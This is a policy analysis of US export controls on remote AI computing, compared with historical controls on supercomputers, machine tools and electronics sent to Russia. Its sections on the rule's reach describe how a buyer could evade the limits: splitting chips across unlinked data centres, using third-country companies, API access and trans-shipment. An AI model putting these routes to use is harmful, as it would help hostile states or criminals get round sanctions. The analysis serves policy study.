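BIS describes the rule's aim in two ways. In the summary, it writes that the restrictions will make it harder for companies from embargoed countries to train advanced models. In the background section, it refers to an amount of computing that can be used for "training or running" them. That section also lists the harms that concern BIS, including cyber-espionage, weapons development and disinformation, most of which people would cause by running a model.

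The licence requirement doesn't depend on either phrase. A data centre that provides too much computing to Chinese companies needs a licence whether those companies train models or only run them. But BIS will review applications case by case, and its officials could reasonably be more lenient about inference if they follow the summary. The published background does not settle how much weight officials should give to the purpose of the computing.

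The limit restricts training much more than deployment. At 40 percent utilisation, a cluster just below the limit would need about a year to reach the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations with 16-bit arithmetic. Reaching California's threshold of 10^26 would take about ten years, or five with 8-bit arithmetic. No company could compete at the frontier at that pace. But the same cluster would be large for most of the dangerous deployments considered earlier.

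### How much deployment the rule can reach

The work of running a model is far easier to split among separate data centres than the work of training one. The chips that hold a single copy of the model have to communicate constantly, but different copies can run independently. The hacking group with 78 accelerators and the state that skims two billion messages a day with 390 would not need to split the work, because each could stay below the limit at a single data centre.

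The more ambitious surveillance programme, in which a model reasons about every message, needs about 23,000 chips. The limit applies to each data centre or linked group, not to the customer's total, so an agency could stay below it by spreading the chips over 31 data centres that did not count as linked. Each supplier would comply, even though the whole programme was 30 times the limit. The agency would have to negotiate with many suppliers, however, and any of them might become suspicious. BIS might also argue that the agency had linked the sites by sending work to all of them, but this might fail because the definition seems to concern data centres that operate as a unified whole.

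Splitting would help less with training. In a discussion of how many AI chips Europe has, Chip Briefing's *Weekly* raises the possibility that distributed training could pool chips at many sites to train a single frontier model. But data centres working together that closely would probably count as linked.

The rule does not apply to data centres inside the United States, because the chips in them are not exported. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) point out in *No Red Flags*, an article for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, that a Chinese company can legally build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad. This conflicts with the rule's purpose of keeping Chinese companies away from American computing power, but it may be less dangerous than the same arrangement in a third country. American courts and investigators have jurisdiction over the data centre, and the rule on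 US persons still applies to anyone who knowingly helps a foreign weapons programme there.

The rule does not restrict users from other countries. A company in India or the Gulf may rent 100,000 chips for any purpose, unless a supplier knows enough to trigger one of the older controls on weapons or military intelligence. A criminal group could rent chips through a company registered in one of these countries. The ownership checks might reveal that people in China secretly controlled the company, but they would not reveal that its owners were criminals.

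It is less clear whether the rule covers access to a finished model. A developer can sell answers through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests to a model on the developer's own chips without giving the customer control of them. BIS's background section covers "direct or indirect access" to computing power, which might include an API if read broadly. But the customer is buying answers from hardware that serves many people at once, and it isn't obvious how a supplier would calculate one customer's share in TPP. If the rule doesn't cover APIs, a Chinese company that could not rent 1,000 chips to run a model could still pay a foreign company to run one for it, provided the foreign company's policies allowed it.

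Open-weight models make this easier. A Singaporean cloud company can download a Chinese developer's model and sell access to it on its own behalf. If the developer has no contract for the computing, there may be no Chinese customer. The rule covers computing provided "to or for" companies from embargoed countries, so it would be more likely to apply if the developer contracted with the cloud company to run the model.

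According to AIAIAI.FYI, SemiAnalysis thinks Chinese developers may respond to the rule by moving training to China and keeping inference overseas. That would make sense, because inference is easy to split into pieces that fall below the limit. The rule would then leave much of China's overseas deployment in place, which matters little if the main concern is China's next frontier model but a good deal if it is cyber-espionage with the models China already has.

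Export law also does not reach an American developer that runs a million agents on its own chips in Texas. President Biden's 2023 order on AI relied on a different law, the Defense Production Act, to require reports about very large training runs and computing clusters. Officials could have learned from these reports where much of the hardware was, but the reports would not have limited what anyone ran on it. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

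### What supporters and critics make of it

BIS calls the rule a logical extension of existing controls. A Chinese company already needed a licence to receive advanced chips, and the government saw no reason to let it use the same chips in Malaysia without one. Supporters had made this argument well before November. In a July 2026 article that Chip Briefing summarises, Michelle Nie called the lack of oversight of cloud computing a glaring gap and urged the government to regulate cloud computing as critical infrastructure.

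Some critics support the rule's aim but distrust how it was drafted. BIS (2026) said in its press release that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan that they had never seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written. Morrison Foerster thinks that some of BIS's statements about the legal status of earlier data centre deals could be challenged. It also says companies should comment on the size of the limit and on how linked data centres are added up. They have until 19 January 2027, and BIS can revise the rule afterwards.

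In *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen*, Patel, Doug and colleagues (2026) favour some restrictions on China but warn that badly designed ones would damage American interests. Parekh is more doubtful about the whole approach and would rather the United States and China kept finding ways to trade in technology. The dispute resembles the one over the H20, because a company shut out of American data centres has more reason to use Huawei's chips.

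None of these arguments is about dangerous uses as such. The rule applies in the same way to a Chinese hospital and a Chinese missile designer until someone applies for a licence, and it does not cover an equally dangerous user from an unrestricted country. BIS calls it an end-use control because the "use" is operating a data centre for certain customers. In practice it limits how much computing is available to companies from particular countries, which is easier to check than the purpose of each task.

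### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress may give BIS broader powers. The Remote Access Security Act would bring some forms of remote access to controlled goods directly under export control law, including the use of advanced AI chips through the cloud. Introl's *Remote Access Security Act* reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 51 votes to 0, and the full House by 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026. The bill still needed the Senate's approval and the president's signature when Li wrote after the vote, in *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*, that geography no longer limited US controls.

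The bill had not become law by early December 2026, and Nanos and colleagues listed it as pending legislation. If the Senate doesn't pass it before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it and the House will have to vote again.

The Act could matter for deployment because its controls would apply to the access itself. BIS might be able to regulate a Chinese company's use of chips in the United States, or require a licence for someone who rents small amounts from many data centres. The Act would only give BIS the power to write such rules. BIS would have to decide whether to include inference, how much computing to allow and how cloud companies should check their users. The Act would not cover Americans using their own chips.

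### The European Union's catch-all rule

The catch-all clause in the EU's dual-use regulation covers unlisted goods that may be intended for weapons of mass destruction or missiles that can carry them, for a military end use in a country under an arms embargo, or for use as parts of illegally exported weapons. The clause would apply to running a model to design a biological weapon as well as to training one for that purpose.

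The military category mainly covers goods that will be built into military equipment or used to develop, make or maintain it. It might therefore not cover unlisted chips that an army bought to run a model for planning operations. The American rules, by contrast, also cover sales to military users.

Another clause covers unlisted goods that are specially designed for covert surveillance and may contribute to internal repression or serious violations of human rights. A general-purpose accelerator would not normally count as specially designed for covert surveillance, even if a state's security service used it only to read people's messages.

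The EU regulation has no limit on rented computing like the one in § 744.24. It covers exports of goods and the electronic transfer of software and technology, and a European data centre that rents out its chips does not obviously do either. The EU also requires authorisation for some technical assistance connected with the uses in the catch-all clause. A cloud company that knowingly helped a foreign weapons laboratory run its models might need this authorisation, but one that simply rented chips to a customer whose purpose it did not know almost certainly would not.

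## What happened when governments controlled the use of computers and machine tools?

Governments had much the same problem with supercomputers and machine tools in the 1980s and 1990s. A supercomputer could forecast the weather or simulate a nuclear explosion, and a milling machine could cut parts for airliners or missiles. Officials allowed some exports after buyers promised how they would use the machines, and then had to check whether the buyers kept their promises.

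### The Cray in New Delhi

India wanted an American supercomputer to forecast the monsoon. It could produce a ten-day forecast in five hours, while less powerful computers took more than 150 hours, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations*. But it could also help design nuclear weapons, and India had exploded a nuclear device in 1974. The United States wanted Americans to operate the computer and make surprise inspections. India considered these conditions an infringement of its sovereignty. By December 1986, after a year of deadlock, the United States had reportedly dropped both demands.

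Washington also held back the more powerful model. India had asked for the two-processor Cray XMP-24 but settled for a lesser model in October 1987, the Los Angeles Times reported in *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer*. An Indian minister told the Rajya Sabha (1987), the upper house of parliament, that the smaller XMP-14 used identical processors but had a lower capacity. The weather centre, NCMRWF, inaugurated the XMP-14 on 25 March 1989.

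The two governments kept the details of their safeguards secret. Martin and Raghuram report in *Fray over Cray* that the computer remained under direct US security until 1994. Cray maintained the computer under the agreement between the two countries, according to the Indian newspaper Business Standard.

The US government later published standard terms for this kind of control in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Security Safeguard Plans (SSPs)*. The buyer promises to use the computer only for approved activities. Security staff monitor it around the clock, decide who may have a password, inspect programs and remove any that fall outside the licence. The computer logs who uses it, and the buyer keeps the logs for at least two years. American officials may inspect the site at short notice, read the logs and analyse any software. The buyer needs permission to upgrade the machine or let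 anyone run programs on it remotely.

The safeguards in New Delhi seem to have worked. In May 1992 the Times of India reported that the weather centre had turned away engineers who wanted to do urgent calculations for a combat aircraft and surface-to-surface missiles (Auerbach 1993, reprinted in *Delayed delivery obsoleted SN1205 before delivery*). Cray's officials, who had an interest in saying the safeguards worked, cited the report as proof, but it came from Indian newspapers that were complaining about American highhandedness.

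The Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore had ordered a second Cray, for $10 million. Cray built it, but American officials spent two years arguing about how to keep it out of weapons work, and India cancelled the order in December 1992. By then India had spent about the same sum developing its own supercomputer, the Param, which linked as many as 256 small, readily available computers. Auerbach reported that the latest Param was 28 times as powerful as the Cray that India had agreed to buy. It cost $350,000, and its 14 buyers included two Russian research institutes. India could use the Param in its nuclear programme without anyone's permission. India's main nuclear research centre and a defence research group also built their own machines, according to Martin and Raghuram.

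Gary Milhollin, director of the Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control, which favoured strict controls, argued that the policy had succeeded because it forced India to do the work itself. The policy may indeed have delayed India. Software written for one fast processor must be rewritten to run well on many slow ones, so a factor of 28 on paper probably meant less in practice. In June 1994, Down To Earth's *Superdoopercomputer at cutprice* reported that another Indian machine, using four processors, still ran the weather centre's program more slowly than the Cray. Its designers expected to match the Cray with eight processors, at a fortieth of the price.

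The delay was short. In 1996 Digital Equipment, an American company, shipped a supercomputer to the same institute in Bangalore, according to US officials cited in The Washington Post's *Made in America?* (1998). India tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. The safeguards had restricted one computer to weather forecasting, but they could not keep supercomputing out of India's weapons programmes.

Officials already worried that people might use supercomputers they didn't own. A declassified summary published by the CIA describes a debate over whether to bar citizens of communist countries from using the US government's own machines. Most agencies wanted a strict ban, but the Energy Department and the White House science office thought the factual case for one was poorly developed. In 1989 the government refused Cray a licence to sell a supercomputer to Technion, an Israeli university involved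 in missile research. A later Cray was bound for a computer centre whose network connected Israel's leading universities, including Technion, according to the Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control's *Israel Gets High-Speed Computers*.

By 2004 exporters had to declare every remote user in a licence application. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *General Policy and Processing Guidance for High Performance Computer Licenses*, a remote site might have to sign safeguards of its own if its users could run any program.

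### Thresholds that followed the market

Individual safeguards suited a trade in a few very expensive machines. As fast computers became common, the United States relied more on a performance threshold, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited the government for Congress, examined these controls in a series of reports with the main title *Export Controls*.

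In January 1996 the Clinton administration sorted countries into four tiers for computer export controls. The third contained 50 countries that worried officials for military or proliferation reasons, including China, Russia, India and Israel. Exporters needed a licence to sell computers above 7,000 MTOPS (million theoretical operations per second) to civilian buyers in those countries, or above 2,000 MTOPS to military buyers. The exporter had to work out which kind of buyer it had.

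The government then raised the threshold repeatedly:

| Announced | Threshold for civilian buyers in the third tier, MTOPS |
|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

From August 2000 the same threshold applied to military buyers. In December 2003 the government dropped the licence requirement for exports of computers of up to 190,000 MTOPS, except to embargoed and sanctioned countries (Bureau of Industry and Security, *High Performance Computer Update*, 2003). The limit had risen 27-fold since 1996.

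Officials tried to keep the limit just above the performance of computers anyone could buy in a shop. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) explains that the government chose 28,000 MTOPS because industry expected computers with eight ordinary processors and a performance of 26,000 MTOPS to be widely available by early 2001. The government depended on manufacturers for such forecasts, which were not always right. One later increase relied on the expected spread of servers with 32 of Intel's Itanium processors, but GAO surveyed ten companies and found only one that had such a system, as IT World Canada reported.

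The TPP limit in the November 2026 rule faces the same pressure, because it takes fewer of the newest chips to reach it. If BIS leaves the limit unchanged, it will cover smaller and smaller groups of chips and eventually ordinary business equipment. If BIS raises it to keep pace with the market, more dangerous work will be possible below the limit.

### American computers in Russian weapons laboratories

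The 1996 rules depended on exporters recognising military buyers, but exporters soon failed to recognise two buyers in Russia, Arzamas-16 and Chelyabinsk-70, which were the country's main nuclear weapons laboratories.

At first, suppliers to Russia's nuclear weapons laboratories went through the licensing system. The New York Times reported that Convex, a subsidiary of Hewlett-Packard, wanted to send the laboratories three computers worth almost $8 million. Russia's atomic energy ministry had claimed that it wanted supercomputers for environmental modelling. But in September 1996 the minister, Victor Mikhaylov, admitted in a letter to the US energy secretary that the laboratories would use the computers to "confirm the reliability" of Russia's nuclear weapons. The United States refused to allow the sale, according to the Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control's *U.S. Says “No” to Supercomputers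 for Russia’s Nuclear Weapon Labs*.

The laboratories bought American computers anyway. In late 1996 Silicon Graphics shipped four to Chelyabinsk-70 without a licence, and an IBM subsidiary supplied others that reached Arzamas-16 through a Moscow reseller. The purchases became known because Mikhaylov announced them in January 1997, not because an inspector discovered them.

IBM's subsidiary pleaded guilty in July 1998 and paid a criminal fine of $8.5 million. Silicon Graphics pleaded guilty in January 2003, more than six years after its shipments, and paid $1 million in criminal fines and $182,000 in civil penalties. The fines may have made other exporters more careful, but they came long after the laboratories received the computers.

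These were relatively easy cases for end-use control because the buyers were among the world's best-known weapons laboratories, and the government had just refused to license similar machines for them. A company that knows only that its customer is a Malaysian cloud provider has much less evidence about the end use.

### Notices and visits

Congress responded by taking some of the judgement away from exporters. Under a defence law passed in November 1997, a company that wanted to sell a computer of more than 2,000 MTOPS to a third-tier country had to notify the Commerce Department first. Commerce passed the notice to the Defense, State and Energy departments and the arms control agency. If any of them objected within ten days, the exporter needed a licence. The law also required Commerce to visit every such computer after delivery.

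The notices worked fairly well. GAO's *Export Controls* (1999) counted 938 of them between February 1998 and March 1999. The agencies objected to 101. They eventually approved 16 of the resulting licence applications, denied 6 and returned 79 without a decision, which in effect blocked the sales. Nine of the 101 objections concerned buyers who had already received American computers without a licence. Officials evidently saw warning signs that exporters had missed. But exporters sometimes cancelled their applications and sold the customer a computer of less than 2,000 MTOPS, which needed no licence.

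The visits went worse. Commerce used its staff at embassies and sent out teams, usually of two agents, for two or three weeks at a time. They noted the computer's serial number, asked who could use it remotely, and looked for signs of military work. Their instructions also told them to notice whether security seemed too strict for a commercial site. GAO's figures for the law's first year were:

| Country | Computers exported | Visits completed |
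|---|---|---|
| China | 191 | 1 |
| Israel | 82 | 42 |
| Russia | 33 | 21 |
| India | 29 | 20 |
| Other countries | 55 | 20 |
| Total | 390 | 104 |

China did not allow American visits until June 1998, and then only under an arrangement that was not legally binding. It refused to let Americans see the 105 computers that had arrived earlier. Another 82 arrived later without the Chinese certificate that the arrangement required, because the United States had not yet told exporters to obtain one. The U.S. Commerce Department considered it futile to ask about any of these computers.

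All 104 completed visits had favourable results, meaning that an official had seen the computer and noticed nothing inconsistent with its declared use. GAO warned that there were limits to what a visit could establish about that use. One further inquiry, still unfinished when GAO wrote, found that a distributor had apparently sold two computers to a military user. The visits could therefore catch a computer that had gone to the wrong place, but a day's visit could reveal much less about how a computer in the right place was used during the rest of the year.

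The Commerce Department complained that the visits took staff away from investigations and would soon become impossible as computers got faster and cheaper, though it gave GAO no analysis to support this. The government ended the advance notices in March 2001.

### Linking ordinary computers

In December 2000 GAO went further and called the whole system ineffective. The rules controlled single machines, but engineers could link many uncontrolled ones into a cluster. People had already built clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts, when the licence threshold was 28,000 MTOPS. An Indian computing centre on a US list of dangerous buyers was advertising its own cluster design.

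In an analysis cited by GAO, Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, warned that ignoring clusters "leads to a false sense of security." Experts at Los Alamos, another such laboratory, added that a cluster was easier to build than to operate. Without a vendor's software, its owners had to schedule programs and move data between machines by hand. This made a home-made cluster less useful, but it still had some value.

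In September 1998, GAO's *Export Controls* found that American manufacturers had few foreign competitors, and Japan, Germany and Britain had similar export rules. Buyers nevertheless got around the American export controls by clustering ordinary American products, which the rules did not cover.

GAO also criticized how the government measured computer performance. The MTOPS figure depended mostly on processor speed and did not account for how fast the machine could fetch data from memory or how well its parts were connected. By 1997 a group of government, industry and academic experts had found that actual performance could differ from the calculated figure by a factor of two. Twenty-five years later, the thresholds for AI chips also left out memory bandwidth, so they did not cover the H20.

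GAO wanted a panel of experts to look for alternatives. Commerce and Defense said they were already reviewing the matter, but they could not produce any documents to show it. GAO had earlier asked the agencies to consider physically modifying exported computers so that buyers could not upgrade them past the permitted level. According to GAO, the agencies never examined the idea. In 2006 the government replaced MTOPS with a new measure (Federal Register, *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance*, 2006).

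In August 2026, US rules still required a safeguard plan, signed by the end user, with any licence application to export a high-performance computer to a third-tier country. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Supplement No. 2 to Part 748* sets out this rule just before its paragraphs on AI chips, which require a purchase order and a calculation of total TPP.

### The Soviet shipyard

In the best-known case involving machine tools, Western governments took years to find out where the tools had gone, even though machine tools seem easier to control than computers because they are heavy and make physical objects.

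The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), through which Western countries and Japan restricted trade with communist states, barred the sale to the Soviet Union of machines that moved a cutting tool along several axes at once. These machines could cut the curved blades of a submarine's propeller very precisely, which makes the propeller quieter.

In 1981 Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese company Toshiba, agreed to sell four nine-axis milling machines to the Soviet Union for the Baltic Shipyard in Leningrad. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms company, supplied the computers that controlled them. Toshiba Machine told the Japanese government that it was exporting simpler machines, which would have been legal, and received permission. The machines arrived in 1982 and 1983.

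The Western engineers who installed the equipment at the shipyard worked for the companies that had broken the rules, and no government inspector visited. The deal came to light only because a former employee of a trading company that helped arrange it wrote to CoCom in December 1985. Japanese officials questioned Toshiba Machine and believed its denial. The police did not act until the spring of 1987, after the United States had pressed the matter and more than four years after the first machine arrived.

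By then it was too late under Japanese law to prosecute the original sale, so the charges concerned later shipments. In March 1988 a court fined Toshiba Machine two million yen, then about $16,000, and gave two executives suspended sentences. Toshiba's chairman and president resigned, and Congress banned imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading company for three years. American officials blamed the machines for quieter Soviet submarines, although the submarines had begun to get quieter before the machines arrived.

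CoCom's rule was a list-based control, and officials applied it to the machine's description on the form, which the exporter had falsified. Lying about a machine's end use is even easier than lying about its physical features, which an inspector can at least check by counting its axes.

### The McDonnell Douglas tools

In 1994 the American aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas was closing an Ohio factory that had made parts for the B-1 bomber and the Peacekeeper missile. It sold some of the equipment to CATIC, a Chinese state company that bought aviation goods for military and civilian use. The equipment was supposed to make parts for 40 airliners that the two companies were building in China. GAO's *Export Controls* (1996) describes what happened to it.

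American officials had plenty of warning. The Defense Intelligence Agency reported that the tools could produce far more than the airliners required. News reports in July suggested that China would build only 20 of the 40 aircraft. The centre in Beijing where CATIC was supposed to install the equipment did not yet exist, so Commerce decided there was no point in inspecting it beforehand. The day before Commerce issued the licences, the US embassy cabled that CATIC had not decided where to build the centre.

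Commerce approved the sale on 14 September 1994 with 14 conditions. CATIC promised in writing to use the tools only for the airliners and related civilian work. It had to store them in one place until the centre was ready, and McDonnell Douglas had to report every quarter once they were installed. Some tools needed passwords so that operators could load only approved programs, and each needed a meter to record how long it ran. One official pointed out that the company's staff could recognise parts for the airliners but could not tell whether other parts were military. Others noted that the meters could not show what a machine was making.

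Problems appeared within months. On 24 March 1995 McDonnell Douglas checked the tools and found six of them in Nanchang, at a factory that made fighter aircraft and cruise missiles as well as civilian products. The company reported this in writing to the US government eleven days later. American diplomats did not go to Nanchang, because China objected to such checks.

The official response was slower. Commerce took six weeks to suspend the licences for four tools not yet shipped. In August McDonnell Douglas asked to leave the six tools in Nanchang to make parts for trainer aircraft and motorcycles, but Commerce refused. Commerce's enforcement office opened a formal investigation only in November, after the Defense Department asked for one. The last of the tools, a huge press for shaping sheet metal, reached an approved factory in Shanghai in August 1996, about 17 months after the discovery.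 The factory already had two such presses, and its managers had no plans to use this one.

GAO concluded that the tools had been moved before anyone could misuse them. One of the six tools, a press, needed a specially designed building, which had no electricity when McDonnell Douglas visited. The other five were still in their crates. The licence conditions therefore worked only because the tools took so long to install.

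The prosecutions also revealed that the diversion began when an American subsidiary of CATIC certified that the press would go to a warehouse in Beijing, knowing that this was false. The subsidiary was fined $1 million in May 2001, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *People's Republic of China Corporate Entity Waives Soverign Immunity* (2001), and also paid a civil penalty of $1.32 million. In November, McDonnell Douglas paid $2.12 million to settle civil charges that included making false statements about the tools' use. The investigation had taken six years, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Imposes $2.12 Million Civil Penalty on McDonnell Douglas* (2001). The Justice Department dropped its criminal charges against McDonnell Douglas, according to Boeing (2001), which by then owned the company.

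### Tools that lock when someone moves them

Several machine-tool makers, including the Japanese companies DMG Mori and Mazak, have since developed a way to counter this kind of diversion. A sensor detects that someone has moved the machine, and the control unit then locks it. The owner has to contact the maker, which can check the new location and user before unlocking it.

Such a device would have made the Nanchang tools much harder to use without the maker's help. It suits machine tools because they weigh several tonnes, seldom move and need expert installation anyway. A skilled owner might still defeat it, for example by replacing the control unit. It also responds only to movement, so a factory that bought a tool for car parts and used it for missile parts in the same hall would never set it off. Location checks for AI chips are a similar idea and would have the same limit.

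### How AI accelerators compare

The controls that worked shared some of these features, though no single case had all of them: there were few machines and few manufacturers, someone trustworthy was on site, the buyer kept needing the seller's help, and an inspector could see what the machine was doing. AI accelerators differ on each feature.

The New Delhi safeguards covered one computer, but the Commerce Department could not keep up with 390 in a year. Millions of AI chips are in use, but a single data centre can hold thousands, so inspectors would not need to visit each chip separately. China's estimated 1.5 million H100-equivalents would fill about 2,000 clusters at the limit set by the November 2026 rule, or fewer than 20 sites as large as Huawei's in Inner Mongolia. Inspectors could therefore visit the largest sites if their governments allowed it. The hacking group with 78 accelerators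 needs only about ten servers, which would be as hard to find as any of the computers Commerce failed to visit.

Accelerators are easier to control in one respect, because fewer companies make them. Nvidia dominates the market, and Huawei's output is still small by comparison. Buyers would also find it harder to replace accelerators with ordinary computers than weapons laboratories did in 2000, since matching one modern data-centre chip might take dozens of laptops. For a very large deployment, the clustering problem mostly involves accelerators that stay below a threshold, such as chips rented in small groups from many data centres.

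Staff on site helped only when they had a reason to report what they saw. Toshiba's engineers had no such reason, while McDonnell Douglas had agreed to inspections as a condition of its licences. A data centre has technicians around the clock, but they work for its owner, who earns money from the customers they would have to report. A government could post its own inspector at a large site, as the United States apparently did in New Delhi. India accepted this to get a computer it badly wanted, but a country that can buy Huawei's chips instead may refuse.

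Cray maintained the computer in New Delhi, so it had regular contact with its customer and could have withdrawn its help. An accelerator's owner depends less on the maker, because accelerators stay useful for years and a cloud company's own technicians can replace a broken one. But customers who rent accelerators depend continuously on the provider, which can cut them off at once. Safeguards like those in New Delhi would therefore fit rented accelerators better than purchased ones, as long as the provider cooperates.

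The comparison fails most clearly on what an inspector can see. A weather forecast and a missile calculation are different programs, so security staff who examined the software could tell them apart. A language model is a single program that can do both harmless and dangerous work, depending on what its users ask. The standard US safeguards define "computational access" as the ability to create, load or execute a program, and exclude people who only enter data into an approved one, as bank staff do with transactions. Under that definition, someone who types questions into an approved chatbot has no computational access, even if the questions are about making a nerve agent.

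Misuse of inference hardware is also harder to catch in time than misuse of machine tools. The Nanchang press was still without power when McDonnell Douglas found it, and the Americans had time to get it moved. An accelerator in a working data centre can begin a dangerous task within seconds. GPT-6.2 Astra typically broke into the simulated Zero Energy network in less than a day, so an inspector who visited monthly would almost certainly arrive after a similar attack had finished.

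In one respect, hardware controls could limit AI deployment more effectively than they limited weapons design. India exploded its first nuclear device 15 years before its Cray supercomputer for weather forecasting arrived, and the Clinton administration argued in 2000 that many military projects needed much more than a fast computer. A supercomputer helped weapons designers, but they could do some of the work without one, and they could keep using their results after losing access to it. A state that wants a model to read its citizens' messages needs computing power for as long as it keeps reading them.

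## How well have end-use rules kept ordinary electronics out of Russian weapons?

The controls on supercomputers and machine tools covered expensive machines, each with a named buyer. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, a coalition that included the United States, the European Union, Britain and Japan tried to control ordinary chips, capacitors and bearings. These goods are much harder to track. Many cost a few dollars and also go into cars and household appliances.

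### What the allies restricted

The strictest of the new rules depended on an item's destination, not its use. According to the law-firm blog Thompson Hine SmarTrade (2023), every item on the allies' high-priority list needs a US licence for export to Russia or Belarus, whether it will go into a missile or a hospital scanner. Judgements about the end use or end user matter mainly in third countries. If a distributor in Turkey orders a listed chip, the seller has to work out whether the distributor will resell it to Russia.

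The United States, the EU, Britain and Japan share a common high-priority list of 50 types of goods, which BIS identifies by customs code. The top tier consists of integrated circuits, which Russia does not make in the quantity or quality it needs. Lower tiers include radio and navigation equipment, other electronic parts, bearings, optical components and equipment for testing circuits. The list has included computer-controlled machine tools since February 2024, according to BakerHostetler (2024). The codes are broad, and one covers processors and controllers of every kind.

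BIS also recommended that sellers of goods under nine of the most sensitive codes (listed in Trade Compliance Resource Hub, 2023) obtain a signed certificate from customers outside the coalition. Mohawk Global, a freight company, notes that the law did not require this. In October 2024, BIS recommended that banks look for red flags in export payments (BakerHostetler, 2025). Banks had more to fear from an order President Biden signed in December 2023, which allowed the United States to impose sanctions on foreign banks that handled payments for Russia's military industry.

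### How far did imports fall?

Russia stopped publishing detailed trade figures in 2022, so researchers have relied on two substitutes. Some obtained Russian customs records of individual shipments, which show the maker, seller and route but became incomplete after 2023. Others used mirror data, adding up what Russia's trading partners reported selling to it.

*Challenges of Export Controls Enforcement* (Bilousova, Hilgenstock and colleagues, 2024) uses customs records to track Russia's imports of high-priority goods. These imports averaged $1.04 billion a month from January 2021 to February 2022. The average fell to $565 million between March and July 2022, returned to $1.04 billion by the end of that year, and was $932 million in the first ten months of 2023.

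That is 10 percent below the pre-war average, but the average includes a three-month rush of buying at the end of 2021, when Russia spent $1.59 billion a month. Without those months, the baseline would be about $890 million a month, and imports in 2023 would be about 5 percent above it. Measured against that lower baseline, the rush brought in about $2.1 billion of extra goods, and imports from March to July 2022 fell about $1.6 billion short. By value, Russia had bought enough in advance to cover the gap, though not necessarily enough of the right parts.

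Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues (2025), in *Trade Sanctions*, tried to separate the effect of the sanctions from that of the war. They compared restricted and unrestricted goods before and after the invasion, and attributed the difference in how they changed to the sanctions. Emlinger and Lefebvre (2025), in *Working Around Sanctions*, checked whether other suppliers had made up for lost imports of each type of product. The most recent figures come from Risinger and Hilgenstock (2026), in *Russian CHP Imports Tracker*, who used mirror data for the KSE Institute at the Kyiv School of Economics.

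| Study | Goods and period | Change in imports |
|---|---|---|
| Bilousova and colleagues | High-priority goods, to October 2023 | 45.5% fall at first, then 10% below the pre-war average |
| Egorov and colleagues | All restricted goods, to December 2023 | 55% fall in banned trade, 27% fall from all sources together |
| Emlinger and Lefebvre | High-priority goods, 2021 and 2023 | Other suppliers fully replaced lost imports for 73% of product types |
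| Risinger and Hilgenstock | High-priority goods, to late 2025 | Fall of more than half for an extended period |

The last row doesn't show that imports fell sharply after 2023, because the sources differ. An earlier edition of the *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock, 2026) warns that mirror data almost certainly undercount the trade. The United Arab Emirates reports no detailed figures, and countries that fear American sanctions have a reason to hide their sales. Egorov and colleagues also found a larger fall when they switched from customs records to mirror data. The customs records are better evidence for 2023, but nobody has equally good data for 2025.

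### The routes through third countries

In both kinds of data, direct sales from the coalition nearly disappeared and China became the main supplier, with about 75 percent of reported sales. But companies based in coalition countries still made at least 44 percent of Russia's high-priority imports by value in 2023, though only 5 percent came directly from coalition territory. Egorov and colleagues found that imports of restricted goods from countries friendly to Russia rose by nearly 150 percent, and that about two thirds of the increase was goods made in countries that had banned their sale to Russia.

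Traders found several ways around the sanctions. *Lost in transit and other ways of working around trade sanctions* (Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov, 2024) describes goods that exporters sent through Russia to neighbouring countries but that never arrived. Other sellers probably described restricted goods as similar exempt ones. In April 2026 the EU used for the first time its power to restrict sales to a country that helps Russia evade sanctions. It restricted sales of machine tools and telecommunications equipment to Kyrgyzstan, according to KSE Institute's *Sanctions and the Russian Economy* (2026).

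Pressure on banks seems to have quickly curbed one supply route. In 2023 Russia typically bought between $1 million and $10 million a month of one tier of electronic parts from India. Monthly purchases had reached $137 million by August 2024, then fell to $7 million in September. In July, a senior US Treasury official had reportedly written to India's banking association, warning about payments for sensitive goods. The timing doesn't prove that the letter caused the drop, but few other measures appear to have worked as quickly.

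Enforcement against sellers was weaker. A Senate report quoted by Kharon called chipmakers' efforts to comply "abjectly lacking" and found that some made only cursory checks on customers. The U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (2026) found weaknesses in how BIS chose risky shipments for end-use checks, recorded the results and followed up on violations in 2022 and 2023. From January 2025 to November 2026, the Commerce Department fined six companies a total of $5.6 million over exports to Russia (YAC News' *U.S. chips made in 2026 found in Russian attack drone* (2026)), less than Russia spent on high-priority goods in an average day of 2023.

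### Why bearings arrived more easily than chips

The controls worked best on goods that few countries make. Before the war, Russia bought most of its top-tier chips from the Netherlands. Hong Kong then became the largest source, but its monthly sales replaced little of the earlier Dutch supply. Risinger and colleagues think some of those chips were Western products that middlemen had resold at a higher price.

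Many countries make or trade bearings and optical parts. Russia replaced its French, German and British suppliers with suppliers in Malaysia, Kazakhstan and Thailand, and its total imports of these goods probably fell little. But Malaysia's sales to Russia collapsed in 2025.

Machine tools are the only tier in which Russia's imports have grown. Weapons factories were expanding, and Chinese makers could supply machines, though the best machines had come from coalition countries. In 2025, China supplied 95 percent of Russia's reported imports of static converters, which change electric current from one form to another. China's share of Russia's imports of parts for radar and displays rose from 39 to 81 percent, but only because other suppliers had left, and the value of China's sales of these parts fell by more than half.

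### What Russia paid

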